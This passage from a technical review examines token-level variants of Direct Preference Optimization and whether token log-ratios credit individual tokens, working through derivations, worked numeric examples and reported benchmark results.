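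Two language models acting as judges also leaned towards TDPO when assessing the Llama models' answers to 200 prompts from Anthropic HH. They preferred TDPO's answer to the dataset's preferred answer 90.5% and 90.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% and 86.2% for DPO. The sampling error of each rate is about 2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers scored 86.5% with one judge and 91.5% with the other, so the test did not clearly separate preference training from ordinary fine-tuning.

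The sharpest disagreement with the 2024 results is about diversity. Zeng and colleagues found much higher entropy with TDPO than with DPO. *TokenRatio* sampled five answers to each of 100 UltraFeedback prompts and grouped TDPO with DPO, reporting that both had lower predictive entropy and more overlap between samples than its own method.

The training settings could explain part of this. Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ by default, ten times the $5\times10^{-7}$ used in *TokenRatio*. A lower rate tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model, where the KL term has little influence. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability. Raising the first token's logit by 0.2 makes its log-ratio 0.095 and the forward KL 0.005. Raising it by 2 makes them 0.566 and 0.434, so the log-ratio grows sixfold while the KL grows 87-fold. If the policies in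 the later experiment stayed close to the reference model, DPO and TDPO would behave almost identically.

The choice of TDPO version matters too, because only TDPO2 contains a lasting pull towards the reference model. *TokenRatio* takes its TDPO hyperparameters from the original paper and code but does not specify which version it ran. The models, prompts and numbers of samples also differed. Zeng and colleagues trained their models on dialogue, starting from a reference model fitted to the preferred answers in that data, and measured entropy on the same kind of dialogue. *TokenRatio* started from public checkpoints and used general instructions.

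Neither diversity test compared the methods at equal divergence from the reference model. Both tests used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and TDPO, but the same $\beta$ can lead to different divergences, and a policy that stays closer to a varied reference model usually remains more varied itself. Raising $\beta$ in DPO might have produced the same entropy as TDPO. The film-review experiments do compare reward at similar divergences, and both research teams found that TDPO1 did better than DPO, though these experiments used one small model and one simple task.

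## Giving tokens unequal weight in the sum

DPO multiplies every token log-ratio by the same β. Several later methods give each token its own weight, on the grounds that a verdict often depends on only a few words. Christopoulou and colleagues give the example of a toxic term that makes raters reject a whole response, and *Se-DPO* that of a factual error in a single token. Write $h_t$ for a token log-ratio and $c_t$ for its weight. The weighted margin between the two responses is

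$$m=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}c_t^w\,h_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}c_t^l\,h_t^l$$

and the loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$. Setting every weight to 1 gives DPO.

Tokens can contribute unequally to the sum even with equal weights, because their log-ratios can differ. Rafailov and colleagues proved that unweighted log-ratios can already express any Bradley-Terry preferences, so the argument for unequal weights is that they could help a model learn from limited data. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to a token's log-ratio $h_t$ is the same for every token in the preferred response, so training pushes to increase the log-ratios in a clumsy phrase as strongly as those in the phrase that made the response preferred.

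### A penalty that varies by position

Changing the weights also changes which policy is optimal. *Se-DPO* derives its weights by replacing β in the penalised objective with a separate $\beta_t$ at each position, then solving each position on its own:

$$\pi(a\mid s_t)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}{Z_t}\exp\left(\frac{R(s_t,a)}{\beta_t}\right),\qquad R(s_t,a_t)=\beta_t h_t+\beta_t\log Z_t$$

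Summing the token rewards in a response leaves a sum of $\beta_t\log Z_t$ terms. These cancel between the two responses at shared prefixes. After the responses diverge, the partition functions differ, so the terms generally don't cancel. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and calls the resulting loss "a principled approximation".

The two-token example shows the size of the error. The rewards, all at the last token, are 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB. Let $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.5$. The first token has no reward, so this policy gives A and B probability 0.5 each. After A, it gives a second A probability 0.982, for a scaled log-ratio of 0.337. The scaled log-ratios of AA and BA differ by 0.337, while their rewards differ by 1. The partition functions account for the remaining 0.663.

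The varying penalty is not what causes the problem. With $\beta=1$ at both positions, the same derivation still misses 0.434. The cause is that each position's problem ignores the reward still to come. If the policy also takes account of the soft value of the next prefix, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{R(s,a)+V^*(s')}{\beta(s)}\right),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta(s)\log Z(s)$$

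where $s'$ is the next prefix. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta(s_t)\,h_t=R(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The soft values telescope exactly as they do with a constant β, so any positive weights $c_t=\beta(s_t)/\beta$ that depend only on the prefix give an exact preference formula. In the example, the weighted log-ratios now total 0.615 for AA and −0.385 for BA, a difference of 1.

*Se-DPO* uses the inverse, $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, although its reward equation also implies $\beta_t/\beta$. With the inverse weights, the two totals in the example would differ by 2.012, and the predicted preference for AA would be 0.882 instead of 0.731.

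The inversion also reverses what a high weight means. In *Se-DPO*, a high weight lets the policy move further from the reference model at that token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, interpret it as a stricter penalty. This is correct for the optimal policy, because doubling a weight halves the log-ratio needed to represent the same soft advantage. But during training, doubling a weight also doubles the gradient on that token's log-probability relative to the other tokens, so the policy may move furthest at high-weight tokens if training stops early.

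Huang and colleagues obtain their weights by asking the starting model to judge the two responses and recording its attention to each token. This takes two extra forward passes per pair but no additional trained model. Their method beat SimPO by up to 4% on AlpacaEval. But for one of the two models, seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens were judgement words such as "Yes" and "True", so the weights may partly reflect the judging task.

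An additional error arises if the weight depends on the chosen token as well as the prefix. For fixed weights $\beta(s,a)$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta(s_t,a_t)\,h_t=R(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)+\bar\beta(s_t)-\beta(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\bar\beta(s_t)$ is the average of $\beta(s_t,a)$ under that policy. The last two terms do not telescope. If the policy gives two tokens equal probability and their coefficients are 0.15 and 0.05, the errors are −0.05 and 0.05. Such errors are small for one token but can accumulate over a long response.

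### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu and colleagues designed TIS-DPO around the idea that training is most stable if the expected reward is the same at every token of a response. They support this with an upper bound on the probability that the preferred response has the lower average token reward. If both responses have 100 tokens, the expected averages differ by 0.2 and each token's reward can vary over a range of 1, the bound is 0.018. With a range of 2, it rises to 0.368, although a higher bound doesn't prove that such errors are more common. The bound relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires token rewards to be independent.

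Real responses don't have equal expected rewards, so the method treats them as samples from the wrong distribution and corrects for this by importance sampling. The ideal dataset would divide each token's probability by $w_t=k\exp(\mu r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants at a given prefix. Dividing the advantages in the objective by $w_t$ has the same effect on the solution as multiplying β by $w_t$, so $w_t$ becomes the weight on the token log-ratio. Since nobody knows the true token rewards, Liu and colleagues estimate them by comparing two models, $\pi_{\mathrm{good}}$, which is biased towards good responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}$, which is biased towards bad ones:

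$$d_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{good}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

They clip $d_t$ to between $L=-0.5$ and $U=1.5$, substitute it for $r_t$ in the formula for $w_t$, and set $k=1$. The weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 for preferred responses, where $\mu=1$, and from 0.22 to 1.65 for rejected ones, where $\mu=-1$.

The derivation is less exact than TDPO's. The weights depend on the token, but the appendix treats them as depending only on the token's position when solving for the policy. The objective also uses the trained policy's advantages, which always average to zero under that policy. So if the weight is fixed at each prefix, only the KL penalty remains, and the best policy is the reference model. The appendix reaches a different answer because it holds the values fixed while the policy changes. TDPO avoids this by using the reference model's values, which don't change with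 the policy.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of making the contrasting models. They gave one model opposite prompts, fine-tuned two models on the preferred and rejected responses, or trained two models with DPO, one of them with the verdicts swapped. They then trained Llama 2 7B on two preference datasets and used the classifier Llama-Guard to judge its answers to harmful requests:

| Method | Safe answers after training on PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers after training on Anthropic HH |
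|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| TDPO | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The improvement didn't make the model less helpful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO scored 7.9 for helpfulness and the best version of TIS-DPO scored 8.0. But the rows for TDPO and the prompt-based version of TIS-DPO have the same helpfulness, harmfulness and MT-Bench scores on both datasets, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

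With all weights set to 1, the share of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF was 74.9%, close to DPO's. Removing the KL term from the full method lowered the share only from 96.7% to 95.3%, so the weights account for most of the gain. Random weights gave 21%, but they are a poor control because Liu and colleagues drew them between $L$ and $U$. If the draw was uniform, about a quarter would be negative, whereas estimated weights are always positive. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would have better tested whether they identify the right tokens.

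### Masks learned during training

SparsePO, the method of Christopoulou and colleagues, starts from TDPO's objective and multiplies the KL penalty at each prefix by a mask $m(s)$. If the mask is positive and depends only on the prefix, TDPO's derivation carries over exactly:

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)=\beta\,m(s_t)\Big[h_t+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{+}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

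where $\pi^{+}$ is now the one-step policy for the masked objective.

The different KL term in the printed loss, noted earlier, comes from a mistake in the appendix derivation. The derivation correctly subtracts the reference model's average of $\log(\pi^{+}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which equals the negative of the forward KL, but the next line replaces that average with the positive reverse KL. For the distributions used earlier (0.5 and 0.5 for the reference model, 0.8 and 0.2 for the policy), the average is −0.223, so subtracting it adds 0.223 to the score, whereas the printed formula subtracts 0.193.

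The masks come from the reference model in one of two ways. The simpler version, MaPO, standardises the model's internal activations across the response and then averages them. Under the printed formula, these values average to zero over a response, so some must be negative, but the derivation needs every mask to be positive. SparsePO trains a small network alongside the policy to compute masks from the reference model's hidden states. Its final ReLU turns negative outputs into zeros, which also violate the requirement that masks be positive.

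In the objective, a zero mask removes the penalty, so the optimal policy would put all its probability on the best token. In the loss, however, it removes the token's own terms, so training gets no direct signal to change the policy there. Christopoulou and colleagues also trained a version with separate masks for the log-ratio and the KL term, but the derivation supports only a shared mask because both terms have the same coefficient, $\beta m(s)$.

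On the leaderboard tests described earlier, SparsePO averaged 6.65 with a shared mask and 6.25 with separate masks, and MaPO averaged 6.45. All three scored higher than DPO (5.74) but lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers (7.22). On code, with 100 attempts per problem, SparsePO with a shared mask solved more MBPP problems than DPO (64.8% compared with 62.4%) but fewer HumanEval problems (42.7% compared with 46.3%).

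The learned masks didn't always stay sparse. In the film-review experiment with separate masks, about 80% of the log-ratio weights were zero at first, but this share fell to as little as 20% during training. The masks for code were less sparse, which Christopoulou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling which tokens made a program fail.

### Weights from an earlier DPO model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, let an external token reward $\hat r_t$ set the weights. In practice, they train a model with DPO first and use its scaled log-ratios as $\hat r_t$. The weights in the second round of training are

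$$c_t^w=1+\alpha\hat r_t^w,\qquad c_t^l=1-\alpha\hat r_t^l$$

where $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\alpha=0.5$, a token with $\hat r_t=0.4$ has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Zhu and colleagues say that a weight below 1 in a preferred response progressively lowers the token's probability. But a positive weight still pushes that probability up, only less strongly.

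These weights depend on the chosen token, which would normally complicate the solution. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the token's reward by its weight instead of multiplying the penalty by that weight. This gives an exact solution to a different objective, in which a high weight shrinks the reward. The solution still uses only the immediate reward, so the partition functions remain in the preference formula.

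Their Theorem 4.4 justifies removing the partition functions. For one preference pair, they add a fixed amount to the margin, which doesn't change which of two policies gives the recorded verdict a higher probability. The argument fails once the loss averages over conflicting verdicts on the same pair. Suppose that all weights are 1, $\beta=1$, and raters prefer AA to BA 73.1% of the time. The partition functions add 0.434 to the margin, so the full formula fits the data when the log-ratios differ by 0.566. With the partition functions removed, the loss reaches its minimum when the log-ratios differ by 1.

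The second minimum isn't necessarily worse. When all weights equal 1, the shortened loss is DPO's, which has its own sound derivation. But the theorem doesn't show that a shortened loss with unequal weights has the same optimum as the formula it came from.

Zhu and colleagues compared TGDPO with DPO on three models, one of which they trained on two sets of rankings. TGDPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers to challenging prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4, it was 2.2 to 4.3 points higher. TGDPO also performed well after longer training. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's was 43.9%.

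TGDPO gave similar results with token rewards from two DPO models trained with different values of β, at 42.8% and 43.9%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is robust to the quality of the rewards. Another of their experiments suggests that reward quality does matter. Starting from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, TGDPO reached 12.8% with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with those from SimPO. DPO and SimPO themselves reached 9.9% and 16.4%.

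### Weights that change with the policy

*Se-DPO* recalculates the weights throughout training because the log-ratios change as the policy learns. For each token, a network with 16 hidden units receives the size of the token's scaled log-ratio and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. Its outputs, rescaled to average 1 within each response, are the weights. The first 4% of training uses ordinary DPO. On a three-billion-parameter model, the method took 6.9% longer than DPO.

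The choice of inputs comes from a statistical argument. Suppose each scaled log-ratio is a true token reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$ is held fixed, the variance of the weighted sum is smallest when each weight $c_t$ is proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$. The method uses the log-ratio's size in place of $|r_t^*|$ and the reference entropy in place of $\sigma_t^2$.

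The minimisation is correct, but it holds fixed a quantity other than the response's reward. If three tokens have rewards of 1, −0.6 and −0.6, the total is −0.2. With equal noise, the proposed weights are 1.364, 0.818 and 0.818, which change the total to 0.382. The weighting can therefore reverse the sign of a response's score, even when the token rewards are known perfectly.

It is also doubtful that rescaling the weights is needed for the reason *Se-DPO* gives, which is to stop the network from reducing the loss by shrinking every weight to zero. Zero weights would make the margin zero and the loss 0.693, which is higher than the loss of 0.313 for a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 1. Doubling all the weights would reduce that pair's loss to 0.127. Rescaling is useful because it stops the network from reducing the loss by inflating the weights in this way.

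The main results are for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which answered prompts from UltraFeedback. One of two reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM, then ranked the answers to make the preference pairs:

| Ranking model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| PairRM, TGDPO | 43.9% | 34.3% | 8.0 |
| PairRM, Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
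| ArmoRM, DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM, TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| ArmoRM, Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO had the highest win rates but the lowest MT-Bench scores. With PairRM, it scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. Longer answers explain only part of the higher win rates. With ArmoRM, its answers to AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its length-adjusted win rate was still higher, at 47.4% compared with 38.2%. The figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so some of the differences could come from separate training or judging runs.

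Freezing the weights at the end of the 4% warm-up gave 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM, far below the 50.6% for the full method. This comparison favours updating the weights, but the frozen weights came from a policy that had barely been trained. Using fixed weights from a fully trained Se-DPO model would have better tested whether the weights need to keep changing.

### A separate comparison at every position

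The method in *TokenRatio*, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), changes the preference model instead of the weights in the sum. At each position $t$, it assumes that a rater would prefer the winner's token with probability

$$p_t=\sigma(S_t^w-S_t^l)$$

where the scores $S_t^w$ and $S_t^l$ are the reference model's Q-values for the two tokens in one version and its advantages in the other. Both versions also adjust for the different prefixes that the two tokens usually follow, using the partition functions or KL terms described earlier.

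This adjustment doesn't justify the training labels. Raters judge only the complete responses, but TBPO treats the winner's token as the preferred one at every position. Suppose each A has a reward of 1 and each B a reward of 0, and raters follow the response-level Bradley-Terry model. They prefer AA to BB with probability 0.881, so the second token of AA also receives the winning label 88.1% of the time. But its advantage is only 1 higher than that of the second token of BB, so the position-level model predicts 73.1%. More data won't remove this mismatch, because these prefixes and tokens already determine both complete responses.

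The Q-value version does better if all the reward arrives at the last token. The second tokens have Q-values of 2 and 0, which give the correct 0.881. At the first position, A and B have Q-values of 1.5 and 0.5, so the model predicts 0.731. The actual frequency is 0.711 if the reference model writes the second tokens. The two numbers differ because the actual frequency is an average of preference probabilities, whereas the prediction applies the logistic function to average rewards. If each A instead earns its reward immediately, the second tokens have Q-values of 1 and 0, and the prediction for them falls to 0.731, even though the preferences between complete responses haven't changed.

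The optimality proof in *TokenRatio* also depends on this position-level model. But the paper reports better alignment and more stable training than other methods on instruction following, dialogue and summarisation. Those results suggest the loss can be useful even where its preference model is wrong. Copying the verdict to every position adds no independent evidence, however, and one mistaken verdict between two 200-token responses produces 200 mistaken labels.

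## Reading token log-ratios as credit for individual tokens

TIS-DPO, TGDPO and Se-DPO all use log-ratios between two language models to estimate how much each token matters. These estimates are useful only if the log-ratios are higher for tokens that improve a response and lower for tokens that make it worse. The theory supports a narrower claim than this, and most of the experiments test it indirectly.

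### What the theory predicts

For an optimal policy, a token's scaled log-ratio equals its immediate reward plus the change in soft value. It is therefore an advantage, not a reward, and it depends on what the reference model would otherwise have generated.

Suppose a model is summarising a post about a job offer of $38,000. At the salary, the reference model writes "38" with probability 0.9 and "250" with probability 0.1, and then always adds "k". The reward is 1 if the summary gives the right salary and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta=0.5$, the soft value before the salary is $0.5\log(0.9e^2+0.1)=0.955$. The scaled log-ratio is then 0.045 for "38" and −0.955 for "250". It is zero for "k" in both summaries, because the previous token has already determined the reward.

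The two scores differ by 1, the true reward gap, but nearly all of that gap appears as a penalty on the wrong number. The right number mattered just as much to the preference, yet its score is close to zero because the reference model would usually have written it anyway. A log-ratio can't exceed $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, since the policy's probability can't exceed 1. At a reference probability of 0.9, the limit is 0.105 before multiplying by β. Correct tokens to which the reference model already gives high probability therefore can't get a large positive score, however much raters care about them, while a bad token's score can fall without limit.

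Part of the penalty can also fall on an earlier word that made the error more likely. If the summary had already called the offer "huge", for example, that word would receive some of the penalty for a wrong salary.

All this holds only at the optimum. Even there, we can't tell from the scores which words made a rater prefer a response, because preferences between complete responses don't determine how reward is divided among tokens.

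### Errors planted in summaries

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who planted errors in summaries of Reddit posts. One poster had asked for a salary of 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level job. In the altered summary, the offer was 250k for a management position. The researchers coloured each token by its scaled log-ratio under their DPO-trained model, Pythia 2.8B, with the fine-tuned starting model as the reference.

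The wrong words had noticeably low scores, and the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even though it followed the first. The appendix has two similar examples, with a false "busted knee" in a summary about running and a false "iPhone" in one about cameras. In each case, the correct summary also had a higher total score.

The theory predicts this pattern for wrong tokens. But three examples judged by eye can't show how often it occurs, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. The planted errors were also surprising as text, since people who ask for 45k are rarely offered 250k, so the low scores might reflect unusual wording instead of factual error. One could test this by making a change that is equally unusual but harmless, such as replacing "38k" with "thirty-eight grand". If that phrase scored as low as "250k", the scores would not be detecting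 errors.

### What beam search tests

In the beam-search experiment described earlier, five beams improved the summaries but larger numbers made them worse. This result is weaker evidence about individual tokens because the search ranked text by its probability under the policy, not by its log-ratio.

Ranking answers by probability can give a different order from ranking them by log-ratio, even for an optimal policy. In the first yes-or-no example with an exclamation mark, the optimal policy writes "No." with probability 0.488 and "Yes." with probability 0.451. A search for the most probable answer would choose "No.", although "Yes." has the higher reward and the higher log-ratio. This is consistent with the theory, because an answer's log-probability under the optimal policy depends on its log-probability under the reference model as well as its reward.

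Rafailov and colleagues ran the same search on a six-billion-parameter model that other developers had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, but more than two had the opposite effects. The theory covers any optimal policy, whatever the training method, so a similar result for PPO is consistent with the theory and suggests that the pattern isn't specific to DPO. At 20 beams, one summary from the DPO model went on to copy the start of the original post, a common problem when searching for probable text. Running the search on the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from the search, and reranking the candidates by log-ratio would test the log-ratios.

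### Ranking solutions by their steps

Yuan and colleagues tested log-ratios on mathematics problems with verifiable answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B to sample eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems, and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained the same model on these labels with several losses, including DPO. To score a new solution, they summed the scaled log-ratios within each step and took the lowest step total. This scoring method draws on their result about running sums of log-ratios.

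The test used 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Three models each generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem, and the scorer picked one. The table gives the average accuracy over these nine settings:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single sample, without selection | 39.1% |
| Log-probabilities of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% |
| Log-ratios after training with KTO, a loss for unpaired labels | 45.7% |
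| Scorer trained on step labels, as in Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| Log-ratios after training with cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Log-ratios after training with DPO | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling completions from it. Yuan and colleagues implemented it themselves, using the same problems and solutions as for their log-ratio method. According to their abstract, the log-ratio method did better with less than 1/38 of the training data, but in the detailed results the figure is for computation: collecting labels and training took 38.8 times as much for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy version of the log-ratio method. The cross-entropy version scored only 0.6 points higher than Math-Shepherd, which could easily be chance with 500 problems, while the DPO version scored 2.6 points higher.

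The results show that training on final answers alone can produce a useful scorer, but the test only measured whether the scorer picked a correct solution, not whether it could find the wrong step in a bad one. A scorer could do well by giving every step of a bad solution a slightly low score. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve accuracy, which averaged 50.1% over the nine settings with the extra labels and 50.4% without them. Yuan and colleagues caution that these labels were noisy and that their way of using them may not have been the best.

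Much of the improvement also came without any training on these solutions. Choosing by the untrained model's log-probabilities added 6.7 points to the accuracy of a single sample, and DPO added another 4.6. Accuracy was still about 50% when the reference model was left out of both training and scoring. The ratio to a reference model, which is essential to the theory, therefore made little difference to the ranking.

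The trained scorers were often poor at solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.2% of the test problems before training and 25.8% after training with DPO. The model trained with KTO was the worst scorer but solved the most problems, 46.6%. A policy that was optimal for correctness could not solve fewer problems than its reference model, so the DPO model's log-ratios can't be the exact advantages for correctness.

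If the fall in accuracy from 0.452 to 0.258 was measured by ordinary sampling, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's must average 0.258/0.452 = 0.57 over the correct solutions that the reference model writes, and 0.742/0.548 = 1.35 over its incorrect ones. Training therefore moved probability towards wrong answers overall, even though the log-ratios were good at picking correct ones. A few wrong answers with very large ratios could explain both results. If so, the log-ratios may be reliable for ordinary solutions but badly misleading for unusual ones.

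In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 1B to tell whether a list of points in a network was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's log-ratios ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model never generated a correct cycle. They also prove that a model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its total probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a probability that starts tiny can remain tiny.

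### Selecting tokens to train another model

A more direct test is to train only on the tokens with extreme scores and see whether they are enough. Yang and colleagues do this with Selective Preference Optimization (SePO). They first train a small model with DPO and calculate its token log-ratios on the preference data. They select the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. They then train a larger model on those tokens alone, using a loss that compares average log-probabilities without a reference model.

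With scorers of about one billion parameters, SePO had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all five models trained. For Llama 2 13B, SePO scored 15.5%, compared with 14.7% for SimPO and 13.5% for DPO. SePO also changes the loss, so its gains over DPO can't be attributed to the choice of tokens alone. SimPO is a closer comparison because it also averages log-probabilities without a reference model, but it adds a margin.

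The experiments that varied the scorer are more informative, because they kept the rest of the method the same. When Yang and colleagues trained the scorer on less of the preference data, results got worse. TinyLlama finished with a lower win rate than it had before training if the scorer was trained on less than 40% of the data. The thresholds were 50% for Llama 2 7B and 70% for Llama 2 13B. When the scorer selected tokens for Pythia 6.9B, one with 1.4 billion parameters produced a win rate 9.15 points higher than one with 70 million. Small scorers gave most tokens similar scores in a bell-shaped distribution, while larger ones gave more tokens extreme scores.

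These differences are good evidence that log-ratios contain information about which tokens are useful for training. However, a useful token did not necessarily decide the preference. Its log-ratio is extreme because DPO changed its probability a lot in the small model, so training on it may partly copy what the small model learned. Training on the same number of randomly selected tokens would show how much any selection helps. Selection also worked less well for mathematics and code, where SePO had the best score in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that leaving out tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

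They also had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens in 1,000 samples. In preferred responses to general instructions, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total reward. This supports the idea that a minority of tokens matter most. Comparing GPT-4's rewards with the log-ratios would test whether the same minority of tokens scores highest on both.

Log-ratios can also serve as token rewards in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues mention reinforced token optimization, which combines token rewards with DPO and PPO. Success with such rewards would not show whether they credit the right tokens. If the token rewards are a DPO model's scaled log-ratios, and the KL penalty uses the same β and reference model, every prefix has a soft value of zero and the optimal policy is the DPO model itself. Finding a better policy would require a change to this setup, such as a weaker penalty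 or an added reward for correct final answers. The improvement could then come from that change.

### Nearly uniform scores

In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined DPO's token scores for a pair of answers to a question about putting five numbers in descending order. They describe the scores as nearly uniform across tokens, although some wrong tokens, including "13", scored lower. Their own method gave higher scores to important words such as "descending order".

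This is a single pair, so it is no stronger as evidence than the planted errors. One would also expect the preferred answer to lack contrast if the reference model already assigned those words high probability. The method gives extra weight to tokens that differ between the two responses, so training pushes those tokens' log-ratios further apart by design.

The total scores were more reliable evidence than a single picture. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, DPO's token scores added up to a higher total for the preferred response 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the new method. DPO's totals failed to favour the preferred response in more than a quarter of pairs.

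Jiang and colleagues also measured the probability of each token within a wrong passage. The policy usually gave the first wrong token a low probability and later ones higher probabilities, because the later tokens fit the mistake already begun. This suggests that a token-by-token search for errors could miss most of a wrong passage. But they measured probabilities, not log-ratios, and a reference model may well show the same pattern.

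Their training data allow a more precise test of credit. They had GPT-4 edit each rejected response to fix its faults while leaving the rest alone, then used the edited version as the preferred response. Each pair therefore shows exactly which tokens changed, so one can check whether the scores change there. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO on these pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.0% on the original pairs. Adding the extra token weights raised it to 22.4%. Part of the gain over the original pairs may come from GPT-4's writing.

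### Different words with the same meaning

Razin and colleagues found a more serious problem when they paraphrased responses. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four short statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. The log-ratios ranked all the original responses correctly, but their accuracy fell to about 2% on the paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%. Conventional reward models, which calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, ranked all the paraphrases correctly.

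The softmax helps explain the difference. Suppose that after some prefix a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each, and "No" and "Nope" 0.1 each. Training prefers "Yes" to "No", so a small step raises the first logit by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$. The logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum rises by about $(0.4-0.1)\epsilon=0.3\epsilon$. The log-ratios change as follows:

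| Token | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | $+0.7\epsilon$ |
| "No" | $-1.3\epsilon$ |
| "Sure" | $-0.3\epsilon$ |
| "Nope" | $-0.3\epsilon$ |

"Sure" loses probability although it means the same as "Yes", and it gains nothing relative to "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove this result generally for one-token responses when only the final layer is trained. However long training continues, the log-ratios stay at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data. In longer responses, raising the probability of the preferred response can directly lower that of its paraphrase, which may then score below a paraphrase of the rejected response.

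An optimal policy would give "Yes" and "Sure" the same log-ratio if they had the same reward and led to equally good continuations. Training can give them different log-ratios because the data and the network leave the scores of unseen alternatives largely undetermined. A low token score may therefore mean only that training favoured a synonym.

The weakness is specific to wording. In larger experiments with six models of up to eight billion parameters, log-ratios were usually less accurate than conventional reward models on paraphrased and translated answers. But when the models had trained on general instructions, log-ratios did as well or better on mathematics and code. These experiments scored complete responses, so they don't show how often individual tokens receive the wrong credit.

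### Scores that change during training

*Se-DPO* tracked token scores throughout DPO training. Its main analysis trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and calculated log-ratios for 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. The set of tokens with the largest absolute scores changed considerably, with only 56% overlap between early and late training. If each set contains a fifth of the tokens, as in the paper's plots, two random sets would overlap by 20%, so the early scores partly predicted the later ones.

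A separate experiment tracked the token weights that Se-DPO's small added network learned. The top fifth of tokens by weight early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the top fifth at the end, and the weights' correlation with their final values started at 0.493. These figures describe the output of a network that was still learning, not DPO's raw log-ratios, and they come from a run that trained only a small set of added parameters.

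Hongzhan Chen and colleagues had reported that DPO's token scores can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. *Se-DPO* attributes this to incomplete training, because the ranking of tokens became more stable during training. But any score gets closer to its final value as training nears its end, especially if the learning rate is falling, so a more stable ranking doesn't show that the scores favour the right tokens.

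The paper also measured how much each token's log-ratio varied over the second half of training. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Log-ratios therefore tended to be least stable where the reference model was most uncertain about the next token. The correlation was stronger for tokens with small log-ratios than for those with large ones.

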